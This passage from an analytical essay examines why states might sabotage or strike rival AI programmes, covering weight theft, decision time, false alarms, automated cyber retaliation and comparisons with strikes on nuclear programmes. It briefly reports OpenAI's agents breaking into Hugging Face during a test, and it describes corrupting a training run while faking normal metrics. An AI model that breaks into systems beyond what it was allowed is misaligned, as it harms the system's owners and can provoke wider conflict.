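In the earlier two-period example, a war costs each state 0.1, and X can expect 1.3 from attacking and at most 1.1 from waiting. Suppose that X has a probability q of getting a copy of Y's model in time, and that the copy would reduce Y's later chance of winning a war from 0.9 to 0.6. Waiting is then worth up to

1.1 + 0.3q

X does better by attacking than by waiting if q is below two-thirds. If Y's improved security reduced X's chance of getting a copy from 80 to 50 per cent, the most that waiting could be worth would fall from 1.34 to 1.25, and X would switch from waiting to attacking. Better protection of weights can therefore give a rival more reason to attack preventively.

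Y can also gain a motive to attack if it discovers that X has copied its weights, because copying threatens the kind of monopoly that Burdette and Demelash thought a state might fight to preserve. Y can then try to destroy the clusters on which X would run the model.

Open release would do more to reduce racing if every developer took part. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace a common rule would set, because none of them can get ahead. Real releases would have a weaker effect because they come later, leave out some private research and also reach foreign rivals.

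### Striking before a model spreads

Once a model exists in many places, destroying one cluster no longer removes it. This makes a late attack less useful, but it can also give a state a reason to attack early.

Suppose X thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Y's new model would give Y a dangerous advantage. A successful strike would be worth 60 to X if the model is dangerous, but would be a loss of 20 if it is harmless. Striking now is therefore worth 12 on average (0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 20). If three months of spying would show whether the model is dangerous, X does better to wait and strike only if it is, which is worth 24 on average (0.4 × 60). But if Y will have copied the weights to dozens of secret sites by then, a later strike is worth nothing, so X does better to strike now, even though the model is probably harmless.

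X could rarely be sure of destroying every copy of Y's model, because Y can make a backup within hours. X would probably have to attack before the training run ended, and even then a saved checkpoint might survive elsewhere. Strict security could give X more time if it led Y to keep very few copies.

The effect of spreading also depends on who gets the copy.

| Who gets a copy of Y's model | Y's lead over X | Effect on a later strike by X against Y |
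|---|---|---|
| X | Shrinks | X has less reason to strike |
| Y, at more of its own sites | Stays the same | The strike can limit how much Y uses the model, but cannot remove it |
| A third state | Stays the same, but X has another rival | The third state keeps its copy |
| Everyone, through open release | Shrinks mainly to differences in chips and skill | The strike cannot stop the model's spread |

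X therefore has most reason to strike soon when it expects Y to spread copies among Y's own sites. If X expects to get a copy itself, it has a reason to wait.

### Copies still need chips

A stolen model is of limited use to a state that cannot run it at scale. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if training compute stayed at roughly GPT-4's level while the compute needed to use a model rose a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model and would still have to pay much more to use it widely. Open-weight models would become less attractive, and less dangerous, for the same reason.

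With a tenth of Y's chips, X might run enough copies of a stolen model to break into a few networks, but not enough to automate research across a whole economy. A theft could therefore remove Y's advantage in some military uses and leave most of its economic advantage intact.

Chips then become the main source of any remaining lead, so data centres may still be worth attacking after the weights have spread. Y could destroy X's clusters to limit what X does with a stolen model, and X could attack Y's to reduce Y's advantage in numbers. Smuggled chips would make both strategies less effective by giving X more computing power in places Y might not know about.

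### More actors to deter

Terrorists or criminals who obtain a model may have no cluster, territory or economy for a state to threaten in return. Brundage argues that they would need only a model good enough to design a pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack, not the best one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose much the same risks as open weights, possibly without any of the measures that reduce those risks.

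Mistakes about blame also become more likely as more actors become capable of an attack. Suppose each actor that could sabotage Y's cluster has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. With three such actors, Y has about a 6 per cent chance of being attacked that year. With twenty, the chance is about 33 per cent, and Y might retaliate against X for an attack by a criminal group.

The United States and China therefore share an interest in keeping the most capable models away from smaller states and non-state groups, even while they try to steal from each other. Brundage thinks each might even want the other to have strong security, much as each generally prefers the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded.

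## What would put states on a hair trigger over AI?

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a government that detects one has only minutes to check the warning. A training run, by contrast, lasts weeks or months. According to Epoch AI, runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. They should reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense.

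However, a rival has less time to decide than the project takes, because it also has to find out about the project and prepare a response:

decision time = time until an attack would be too late − time to notice − time to prepare

Suppose Y will have a dangerous model in nine months, X's spies need three months to notice, and sabotage takes two months to prepare. X's leaders then have four months to decide whether to order it. If Y worked 1.9 times as fast, it would finish in 4.7 months, and X would have no time left. X could regain some time by preparing in advance, but Y might mistake the preparations for an imminent attack.

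### Faster research

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that AI developers could make years of progress in months or less if AI did most of their research, because a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher at once. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

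METR, an outside non-profit research group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though people still controlled the research.

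Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR only tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

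Published models show less sign of a sudden change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

Both findings could be right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi points out that the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted. A foreign government that followed only public releases could therefore see steady progress while a developer's unreleased models pulled ahead.

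Even if AI research went twice as fast, states would still have months to make a decision. Research would have to go about 52 times as fast to fit a year's progress into a week. Delaney thinks a transition over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, but that a much faster one might surprise it and a much slower one might not make the United States dominant.

Noticing a change is easier than agreeing on what it means. The researchers behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had inside access but remained very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence they had found most informative. In Gan's scenario, the leader covers the second half of the path in three months, and another study as long as METR's, at 11 weeks, would take up most of that time.

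Anthropic judged that its mid-July models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought the models plausibly had, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A rival government would have even more trouble telling when a developer had crossed such a threshold.

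### Secret access that may expire

X can prepare for sabotage by breaking into Y's networks long before it decides whether to attack. But Y might fix the flaw X used, change its passwords or replace the equipment, so X has a reason to use its access before losing it.

In the earlier example, striking at once was worth 12 to X, and waiting three months to learn whether Y's model was dangerous was worth 24. Suppose the strike depends on hidden access to Y's cooling system. If X has a 2 per cent chance of losing that access each month, waiting is worth 22.6. At 30 per cent a month, waiting is worth only 8.2, so X does better to strike now. If X had three independent ways in, each with a 30 per cent monthly risk of loss, it would have a 72 per cent chance of keeping at least one for three months, so waiting would again be better.

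In practice, hackers can keep access to a network for years. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The group broke into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, and kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

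Volt Typhoon often got in through flaws in routers and firewalls, then used legitimate accounts and software already on the network, which made it less dependent on the original flaw. It also kept its stolen passwords up to date. In one case it probably copied the central database of accounts from three servers over four years.

If hackers had a 20 per cent chance of losing access each month, a foothold would have about a 1 in 650,000 chance of lasting five years. At 2 per cent a month, the chance would be about 30 per cent. The five-year cases may be unusually long-lived, and hackers may lose access much sooner at a well-defended AI laboratory. Still, Volt Typhoon's patience is evidence that states don't always feel pressure to use access before they lose it. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May an official US statement that Chinese hackers had placed malware and access points across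 critical infrastructure.

The American agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. They warned that its access could let it interfere with server-room heating and cooling and with energy and water controls. An intruder's purpose would be harder to judge at an AI laboratory, because someone who had reached the weights might intend to steal them, follow the laboratory's progress or spoil a training run.

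The pressure to use access quickly is greatest when a crisis begins. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to prepare to isolate vital systems from other networks in a crisis. An intruder who expected to lose access this way might act before the operators disconnected. Y could avoid creating this deadline by keeping the most important systems isolated all the time.

### Automated responses

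Governments' own software may also leave them less time to decide. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish AI that advises leaders on whether to use force from automated self-defence, such as automated responses to cyberattacks, in which a machine could in effect start a conflict.

The danger depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it wrongly disconnects a server, the owner loses some work, but if it wrongly attacks another country's network, that country may respond. Suppose each side takes six hours to review an attack before replying. Ten replies would take 60 hours, which gives diplomats time to intervene. If both sides' software replied within a second, ten replies would take at most ten seconds.

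A low error rate does not remove the danger, because the software examines many events. Suppose it checks 10,000 suspicious events a day and wrongly classes 1 in 100,000 as an attack that calls for retaliation. It would start a needless retaliation about every ten days. If an officer had to approve each retaliation and caught 99 per cent of the errors, a mistake would get through about once in 1,000 days. But Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output. If that bias meant the officer caught only one error in ten, a mistake would get through about every 11 days.

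Automated systems could also attribute an attack to the wrong party. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no government had ordered the attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese state network instead, automatic retaliation could have punished the United States for a company's accident.

Ordinary breakdowns can also cause confusion. Zvi's *AI #195* describes a rise in computer incidents in November 2026 that organisations mostly attributed to AI overloading their systems or to hurried security updates. During a crisis, a government might doubt such an explanation, especially if the failure had stopped a large training cluster.

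### A crisis over something else

A dispute over Taiwan could give leaders less time to decide, even if AI itself had not changed. Leaders would already be making decisions within hours, and data centres might be among the targets. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Attacks made for other reasons could also disrupt AI programmes. The 2024 US intelligence assessment, which CISA quotes, judged that a Chinese cyber strike on infrastructure would aim to impede American decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. Such an attack on a power grid might also stop a training run. American leaders would then have to decide whether China had meant to attack their AI programme, and if they wrongly concluded that it had, they could strike Chinese data centres in return.

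Planning attacks on data centres in advance would shorten the time between a decision and a strike. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports a call for the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI. Such preparation might lead China to raise its estimate of the chance of an American attack, even though governments plan for many wars they never fight. In Schelling's game, a rise in the estimated chance of attack from 10 to 20 per cent was enough to make a peaceful state strike first.

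Data centres that also support military systems create a further danger. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes war games in which players discussed attacking a rival's military networks. Some worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's algorithms with old information, making them perform worse. CSIS also warns against blinding a nuclear rival, because doing so might trigger an automated launch system like the one the Soviet Union developed.

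### What states can see of each other's work

Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China cannot observe each other's most advanced AI work well enough for MAIM to be reliable. For example, the United States might miss a powerful new model design in China and fail to act before China became dominant. Or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project.

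Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold thinks they are poor guides to progress because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

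Spies could also miss a breakthrough because it comes too quickly for them to report, or because it happens in one of many laboratories spread over several sites. He counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models, and thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to their government. States may also spread false information to hide their progress. More spying could raise tensions, since the target cannot easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its work.

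Arnold fears that these uncertainties could lead to a spiral in which each state attacks because it expects the other to. He explains how the errors could arise but does not estimate how common they would be. The DeepSeek case shows that governments can miss an important advance, but the surprise did not lead anyone to attack.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose X regularly assesses Y's programme, and at each assessment there is a 2 per cent chance that Y has made a dangerous breakthrough. X's warning system detects 90 per cent of real breakthroughs and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases.

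In 1,000 assessments there would be 20 real breakthroughs, and the system would detect 18 of them. It would also give 98 false alarms in the other 980 cases. The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore

18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 15.5 per cent, or about 16 per cent

X would be wrong about five times in six if it attacked whenever the alarm sounded. The alarm system is fairly accurate, but real breakthroughs are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

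A second signal with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. The table shows what happens in 1,000 assessments if X acts only when every signal gives an alarm.

| Signals required | Breakthroughs detected | Breakthroughs missed | False alarms | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| Two | 16.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 62% |
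| Three | 14.6 | 5.4 | 1 | 94% |

Requiring two signals cuts false alarms by 90 per cent but makes X miss nearly twice as many breakthroughs. If only one gives an alarm, the two signals cancel out, and the chance of a breakthrough returns to 2 per cent.

The signals must rely on different evidence. Satellite pictures of a new data centre and its chip purchase records might both mislead X about the same cloud project. If half of the false alarms from one signal had a cause that would also trigger the other, two alarms together would be right only about 23 per cent of the time. A report from someone inside the laboratory would be a better check on the satellite pictures than more evidence about chips.

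Deception makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If monitoring detects 90 per cent of breakthroughs, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated chance that Y has made one from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If Y's secrecy cuts detection to 50 per cent, the estimate falls only to about 1.1 per cent.

X's prior belief matters too. If evidence of faster research raised the chance of a breakthrough at each assessment from 2 to 10 per cent, a single alarm would be right half the time. A report like METR's could therefore make a rival more likely to believe the next alarm.

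As in Schelling's rule, whether X should attack also depends on how bad each error would be. After one alarm, the odds against a real breakthrough are about 5.4 to 1, so X should attack only if missing one would be more than 5.4 times as bad as attacking needlessly, assuming a strike would work. Leaders who thought it ten times as bad would attack on one alarm, even though it was probably false. If they thought a needless attack on a nuclear power would be just as bad as a missed breakthrough, they would wait for a second signal. They can wait with little risk while months of training remain, but not if Y will finish tomorrow.

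### When doubt restrains

Arnold's spiral depends on frightened leaders choosing to act. Leaders often wait instead, as Israel's did in 1973 despite an accurate warning. They may doubt that an attack would work, fear retaliation or hope for better information. Pre-emptive wars are also rare, which suggests that fear alone seldom leads to one.

States can also respond to an exaggerated threat without attacking. According to Minval Politika's account of an essay in *Foreign Policy*, the US Air Force predicted in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The forecast was based on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and it was wrong. The United States sped up its own missile programme but did not attack. The false alarm contributed to an arms race, and a mistaken estimate about AI is much more likely to do the same than to lead to a missile strike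 on a data centre.

The 2023 CSIS games give some experimental evidence. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government.

In the opening crisis, uncertainty about the rival's AI did not make players significantly more aggressive overall. Players who knew the rival's capabilities and players who did not both combined diplomacy with other measures. Those who did not know used diplomacy more, to resolve the uncertainty, and some were willing to slow operations to give talks more time. However, they also tested the rival with moderately forceful measures more often. Such measures made up 60 per cent of their responses, compared with 36 per cent in the other group.

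CSIS had scripted the rival to keep escalating. After the rival launched widespread conventional attacks, players who did not know its AI capabilities responded with significantly stronger conventional strikes than the other players did. They hoped a forceful response would stop the fighting from spreading, and they stayed below the nuclear threshold.

The games had only 29 players, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect in the opening crisis, and the scenario was not about stopping a rival's AI programme. But the results suggest that the same doubt can make leaders more cautious in peacetime and more willing to use force once fighting has begun. A false alarm about AI would therefore be more dangerous during a war over Taiwan than during peacetime competition, because leaders would have less time to wait for a second signal and less peace to preserve.

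## Which comparisons with nuclear, cyber and other arms hold?

No state is known to have attacked a great power's AI programme to stop it getting ahead, so forecasts of such an attack rely on comparisons with older weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, and MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because any attack would bring devastating retaliation. Such a comparison misleads if the new case lacks the features that explain the old one. The table covers several comparisons, using the same six features for each. Its last column is about the harm from losing an asset, such as a data centre, or from using a weapon.

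| | Can a rival see it? | Can its owner copy it? | Does it survive a strike? | How fast does it act? | Can outsiders tell civil from military use? | Does the damage deter by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Yes, if the site is large | No, the owner has to buy more chips | Rarely, though other sites may | Weeks or months per training run | No | Weakly |
| **Model weights** | No | Yes, within hours | Yes, if a copy exists elsewhere | At once, on suitable chips | No | No |
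| **AI used as a weapon** | Drones yes, software no | Software yes | Depends on where it runs | Seconds to weeks | Often not | Only if it could do damage on a nuclear scale |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Silos yes, submarines no | No | Enough of them do | About half an hour | Mostly yes | Yes |
| **Uranium enrichment plants** | Often, though states have hidden some | No | Rarely, unless deep underground | Months or years to a bomb | Only with inspections | No |
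| **Malware** | No | Yes | Yes, until the target repairs the flaw | Seconds, after months of preparation | Often not | Rarely |
| **Biological agents** | No | Yes, by growing more | Yes, if samples exist elsewhere | Days to weeks | No | Somewhat, but they may also harm the user |

Training compute is most like a uranium enrichment plant. Both are expensive, fairly easy to damage and slow to produce results, and both have peaceful uses. Model weights are more like malware or a biological agent, because their owner can hide them and make more. Neither compute nor weights have much in common with a nuclear weapon.

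### Vulnerable cities and vulnerable data centres

Mutual assured destruction works because neither superpower can protect its cities. If two rivals cannot protect their data centres, they are also vulnerable to each other, but they would lose far less in an attack.

Suppose Y would gain 100 by dominating X. If Y would lose 10,000 in a nuclear reply, a chance of about 1 per cent that X replies that way is enough to deter Y from trying. If Y risks only losing a cluster worth 20 to sabotage, Y should go ahead unless the sabotage has more than a five-in-six chance of working.

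Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that mutual nuclear vulnerability may be unique because a few warheads can do so much damage. He adds that a state losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to disable its rival's stronger one. If its programme has little chance of winning, the state loses little when the rival retaliates against it and gains a great deal by disabling the rival's, whereas no government could reason this way about an exchange of nuclear strikes on cities.

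The timing also differs. Under MAD, X can wait until Y has attacked and still punish it. To stop Y's AI project, X has to damage it before Y succeeds and can copy the weights, so X must act on a forecast. X also has to judge for itself which of Y's training runs is dangerous, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

AI has no equivalent of the second-strike capability that submarines give a nuclear power. X can hide copies of its weights, but hiding the chips that run them would be harder. As Fearon stresses, X's nuclear forces would survive, but few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre.

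The comparison with MAD is therefore weak for data centres. It would be stronger for AI weapons that could shut down a country's power and water, and Mueller accepts that AI may make societies vulnerable enough for some of the logic of nuclear deterrence to apply. If deterrence failed, attacks on data centres would do much less harm than a nuclear war, but this also makes leaders more willing to take the risk.

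### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer match, because they were meant to stop a rival from acquiring a powerful technology. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* identifies more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had other causes, such as the Iran-Iraq War. The table includes Stuxnet, which was a cyberattack, and the later strikes on Iran in 2025.

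| Attack | Target | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied bombing in Norway, 1943 | The heavy-water plant that supplied Germany's programme | A few months of production | Germany tried to ship its heavy water out, and saboteurs sank the ferry |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Disputed | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | A reactor at al Kibar that was not yet running | Apparently permanent | Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have built another reactor |
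| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | Less than three months, by Slayton's estimate | Iran replaced machines and continued enriching uranium |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites | A few months to two years, by different American estimates | Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors |

Estimates of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ because they come from different stages of assessment, and perhaps because of politics. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon said one to two years. The bombs wrecked much of Iran's equipment, but inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Less than a year later, the United States and Israel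 were at war with Iran again.

Iran's uranium stockpile was rather like a set of checkpoints from a training run, because it preserved the results of earlier work even if the plant was destroyed. An AI developer is in a better position than Iran was, because it can store copies of its checkpoints in a dozen places, whereas Iran could only move or divide its uranium.

The number of targets explains much of the difference between Syria and Iran. According to Fuhrmann, Iraq and Syria each had one main facility that the rest of the programme depended on. Writing before the 2025 strikes, he thought an attacker would probably have to destroy six sites in Iran. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one site, its chance of destroying all six is 53 per cent. The United States and China each have many large data centres, owned by several competing companies, so they resemble Iran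 more than Syria.

Syria relied on North Korean help to build its reactor, and Iraq relied on France to supply Osirak. A state that cannot make its own advanced chips also depends on foreign suppliers, so an attack could delay it for longer than a state that can.

### Did the attack on Osirak speed up Iraq's programme?

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor that Iraq would otherwise have produced several bombs. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

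Braut-Hegghammer's case depends on what Iraq was doing before the raid. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* explains that she used material unavailable before the 2003 invasion, which showed a drifting programme with inconsistent political support. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief based on her article, she adds that Iraq wanted the know-how to run a more suitable reactor later, out of sight of inspectors, and did not mean to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak.

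Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, after a decade of determined work. Nobody can know how Saddam Hussein would have used a working reactor. Both sides could be partly right, because an attack can make a project more difficult and also make its owner more determined to finish it.

Suppose Iraq's programme had 20 units of work left and Iraq was doing 1 unit a year, so it would have finished in 20 years. If the raid doubled the remaining work to 40 units but led Iraq to do 4 units a year, Iraq would finish in 10 years. A strike delays a programme only if it increases the remaining work by a larger factor than it increases the work done each year.

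AI developers may have less room to increase their efforts than Iraq had, because they are already racing. But a government might respond to an attack by pooling the chips and researchers of companies that had been competing, and by hiding its next cluster. Iraq also hid facilities, and some escaped American bombing in 1991 partly because the United States did not know about them.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state that has just begun may decide that starting again isn't worth it. One that has partly developed the technology could either give up or speed up, and one that has mastered it may speed up. The leading AI powers belong in the last group, so an attack on one of them is more likely to backfire than the raid on Syria was.

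### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly authoritarian, and if the two states' foreign policies diverged.

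Their estimate for the effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. A positive number means that an attack is more likely. This is good evidence of an effect, but its size is very uncertain. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result. That rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the data included the right cases.

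More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. Fuhrmann's historical survey contains several apparent exceptions. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military consequences. India dropped a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the Syrian reactor that Israel then destroyed. The discrepancy may arise because the statistics cover plans as well as attacks. Leaders may consider an attack without worrying much about the consequences, then think harder about them before ordering it.

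The most relevant cases for the United States and China are those in which one great power considered attacking another's nuclear programme in peacetime. Fuhrmann describes three, none of which led to an attack. They are American proposals to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, American plans against China in the early 1960s, and Soviet plans against China in 1969. The American options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The only strike he mentions on a nuclear-armed state's facilities came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed.

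Three cases are too few to prove that great powers will always hold back, and sabotage is now easier to carry out from a distance. But they are consistent with the earlier conclusion that missile strikes on training clusters are more likely in war than in peacetime.

The findings about regime type are harder to apply. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had an undemocratic target, which suggests that American leaders would worry more about a Chinese breakthrough than about a British one. China would have no such reassurance about an American breakthrough. A rival's being a democracy would also do little to reassure a government that feared the rival would lose control of its AI.

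### Stuxnet and restraint in cyber conflict

Stuxnet is the best-known example of sabotage by malware. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings, so the machines broke down for no obvious reason. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of them.

A saboteur could try something similar on a training run by corrupting the model while making the usual measurements look normal. Developers would have some advantages over Iran's engineers. They test their models repeatedly, and they can return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a broken centrifuge has to be replaced. The saboteur might also get only one good chance. Once security researchers had found Stuxnet, Iran could study how it worked and repair the flaws it used.

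Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. In 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and others overwhelmed the websites of American banks. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States responded with military force. The American government answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges.

Several things help keep these conflicts below the level of war. Most cyber operations are for spying, so the intruder wants the network to keep running. Damage is usually temporary and rarely kills anyone, so a victim that replied with missiles would look like the aggressor. The victim may also need weeks to work out who was responsible, and can then retaliate secretly with its own hackers. The shortage of experts that Sulmeyer described has also helped, but this is not self-restraint, and AI could ease the shortage.

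On this evidence, one act of sabotage against an AI cluster would probably not start a war, which makes sabotage safer than bombing but also more tempting. The evidence that a long campaign would not start one is weaker. Even if none of 100 past operations had led to war, the risk per operation could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the earlier example, X needed 14 operations to delay Y by seven months. At that risk, the chance that at least one would lead to war is about 35 per cent.

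Past victims also knew they could recover. Leaders who thought losing a training run would leave their country permanently weaker might not treat it as just another computer incident.

### The dead zone for arms control

States have sometimes avoided dangerous competition by agreeing to limit their weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why this has worked for some technologies but not others, given that almost all have both civil and military uses.

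Their answer depends on two characteristics of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, a state needs intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The second is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

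Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Military and civil uses are easy to distinguish | Military and civil uses are hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Agreements in 2 of 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements in 3 of 6 cases, such as nuclear technology |
| **Wide use** | Agreements in 16 of 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft, though victors imposed three of them | An agreement in 1 of 5 cases, which include cyber weapons, recent drones and modern space technology |

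The bottom right is the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal that the inspected state can't safely show them. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on open launch pads. The superpowers could therefore tell them apart from a distance, and they agreed on limits without inspections.

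By contrast, several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. It also feared that inspections would expose sensitive information about its other space systems.

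Civilian and military uses are as hard to tell apart in nuclear energy as in space technology, but nuclear energy has far fewer uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI because AI is used more widely. Its inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets.

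The historical pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe classified both the technologies and the results themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of these is motor vehicles, which states never seriously tried to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons. AI is therefore not in their data, and applying their theory to it is a reasonable extrapolation.

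It also applies better to models than to the hardware they run on. Inspectors could count chips or measure a site's power supply without reading any code. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues regard chips as a possible point of control, much as uranium was for nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe are doubtful, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek produced competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. A limit on large clusters would be easier to check than a limit on what models can do, but it would restrain states less as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

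### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and keep records that auditors can follow. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

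Companies might join for commercial reasons. Buyers pay more for wood with a recognised environmental certificate, and the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also offer help that companies cannot provide themselves, such as the customs checks that 86 countries carry out on diamonds under the Kimberley Process.

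The proposal has a serious weakness as a way to prevent attacks on AI programmes. X is most likely to fear a general model that Y trained for civilian use and could put to military use within days. X would learn nothing about that model from a watermark on Y's missiles. Y could also break the rules by secretly using an unmarked civilian model, and inspectors would again have to look inside it to find out.

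Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if no state could keep a secret lead for long or gain much by cheating, and if the rules did not force companies to reveal damaging information. They also assume that being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its rivals. If it did, the cartel would be most likely to fail, and states would have the strongest motive for preventive attack. The cartel could still reduce lesser dangers, such as a state mistaking a rival's delivery drones for a hidden air force.

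Inspections could help an attacker. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a state can use what its inspectors learn to choose targets for war or find openings for sabotage. An auditor who can confirm that a military cluster is separate from the civilian network also knows where the cluster is and how it connects to the outside.

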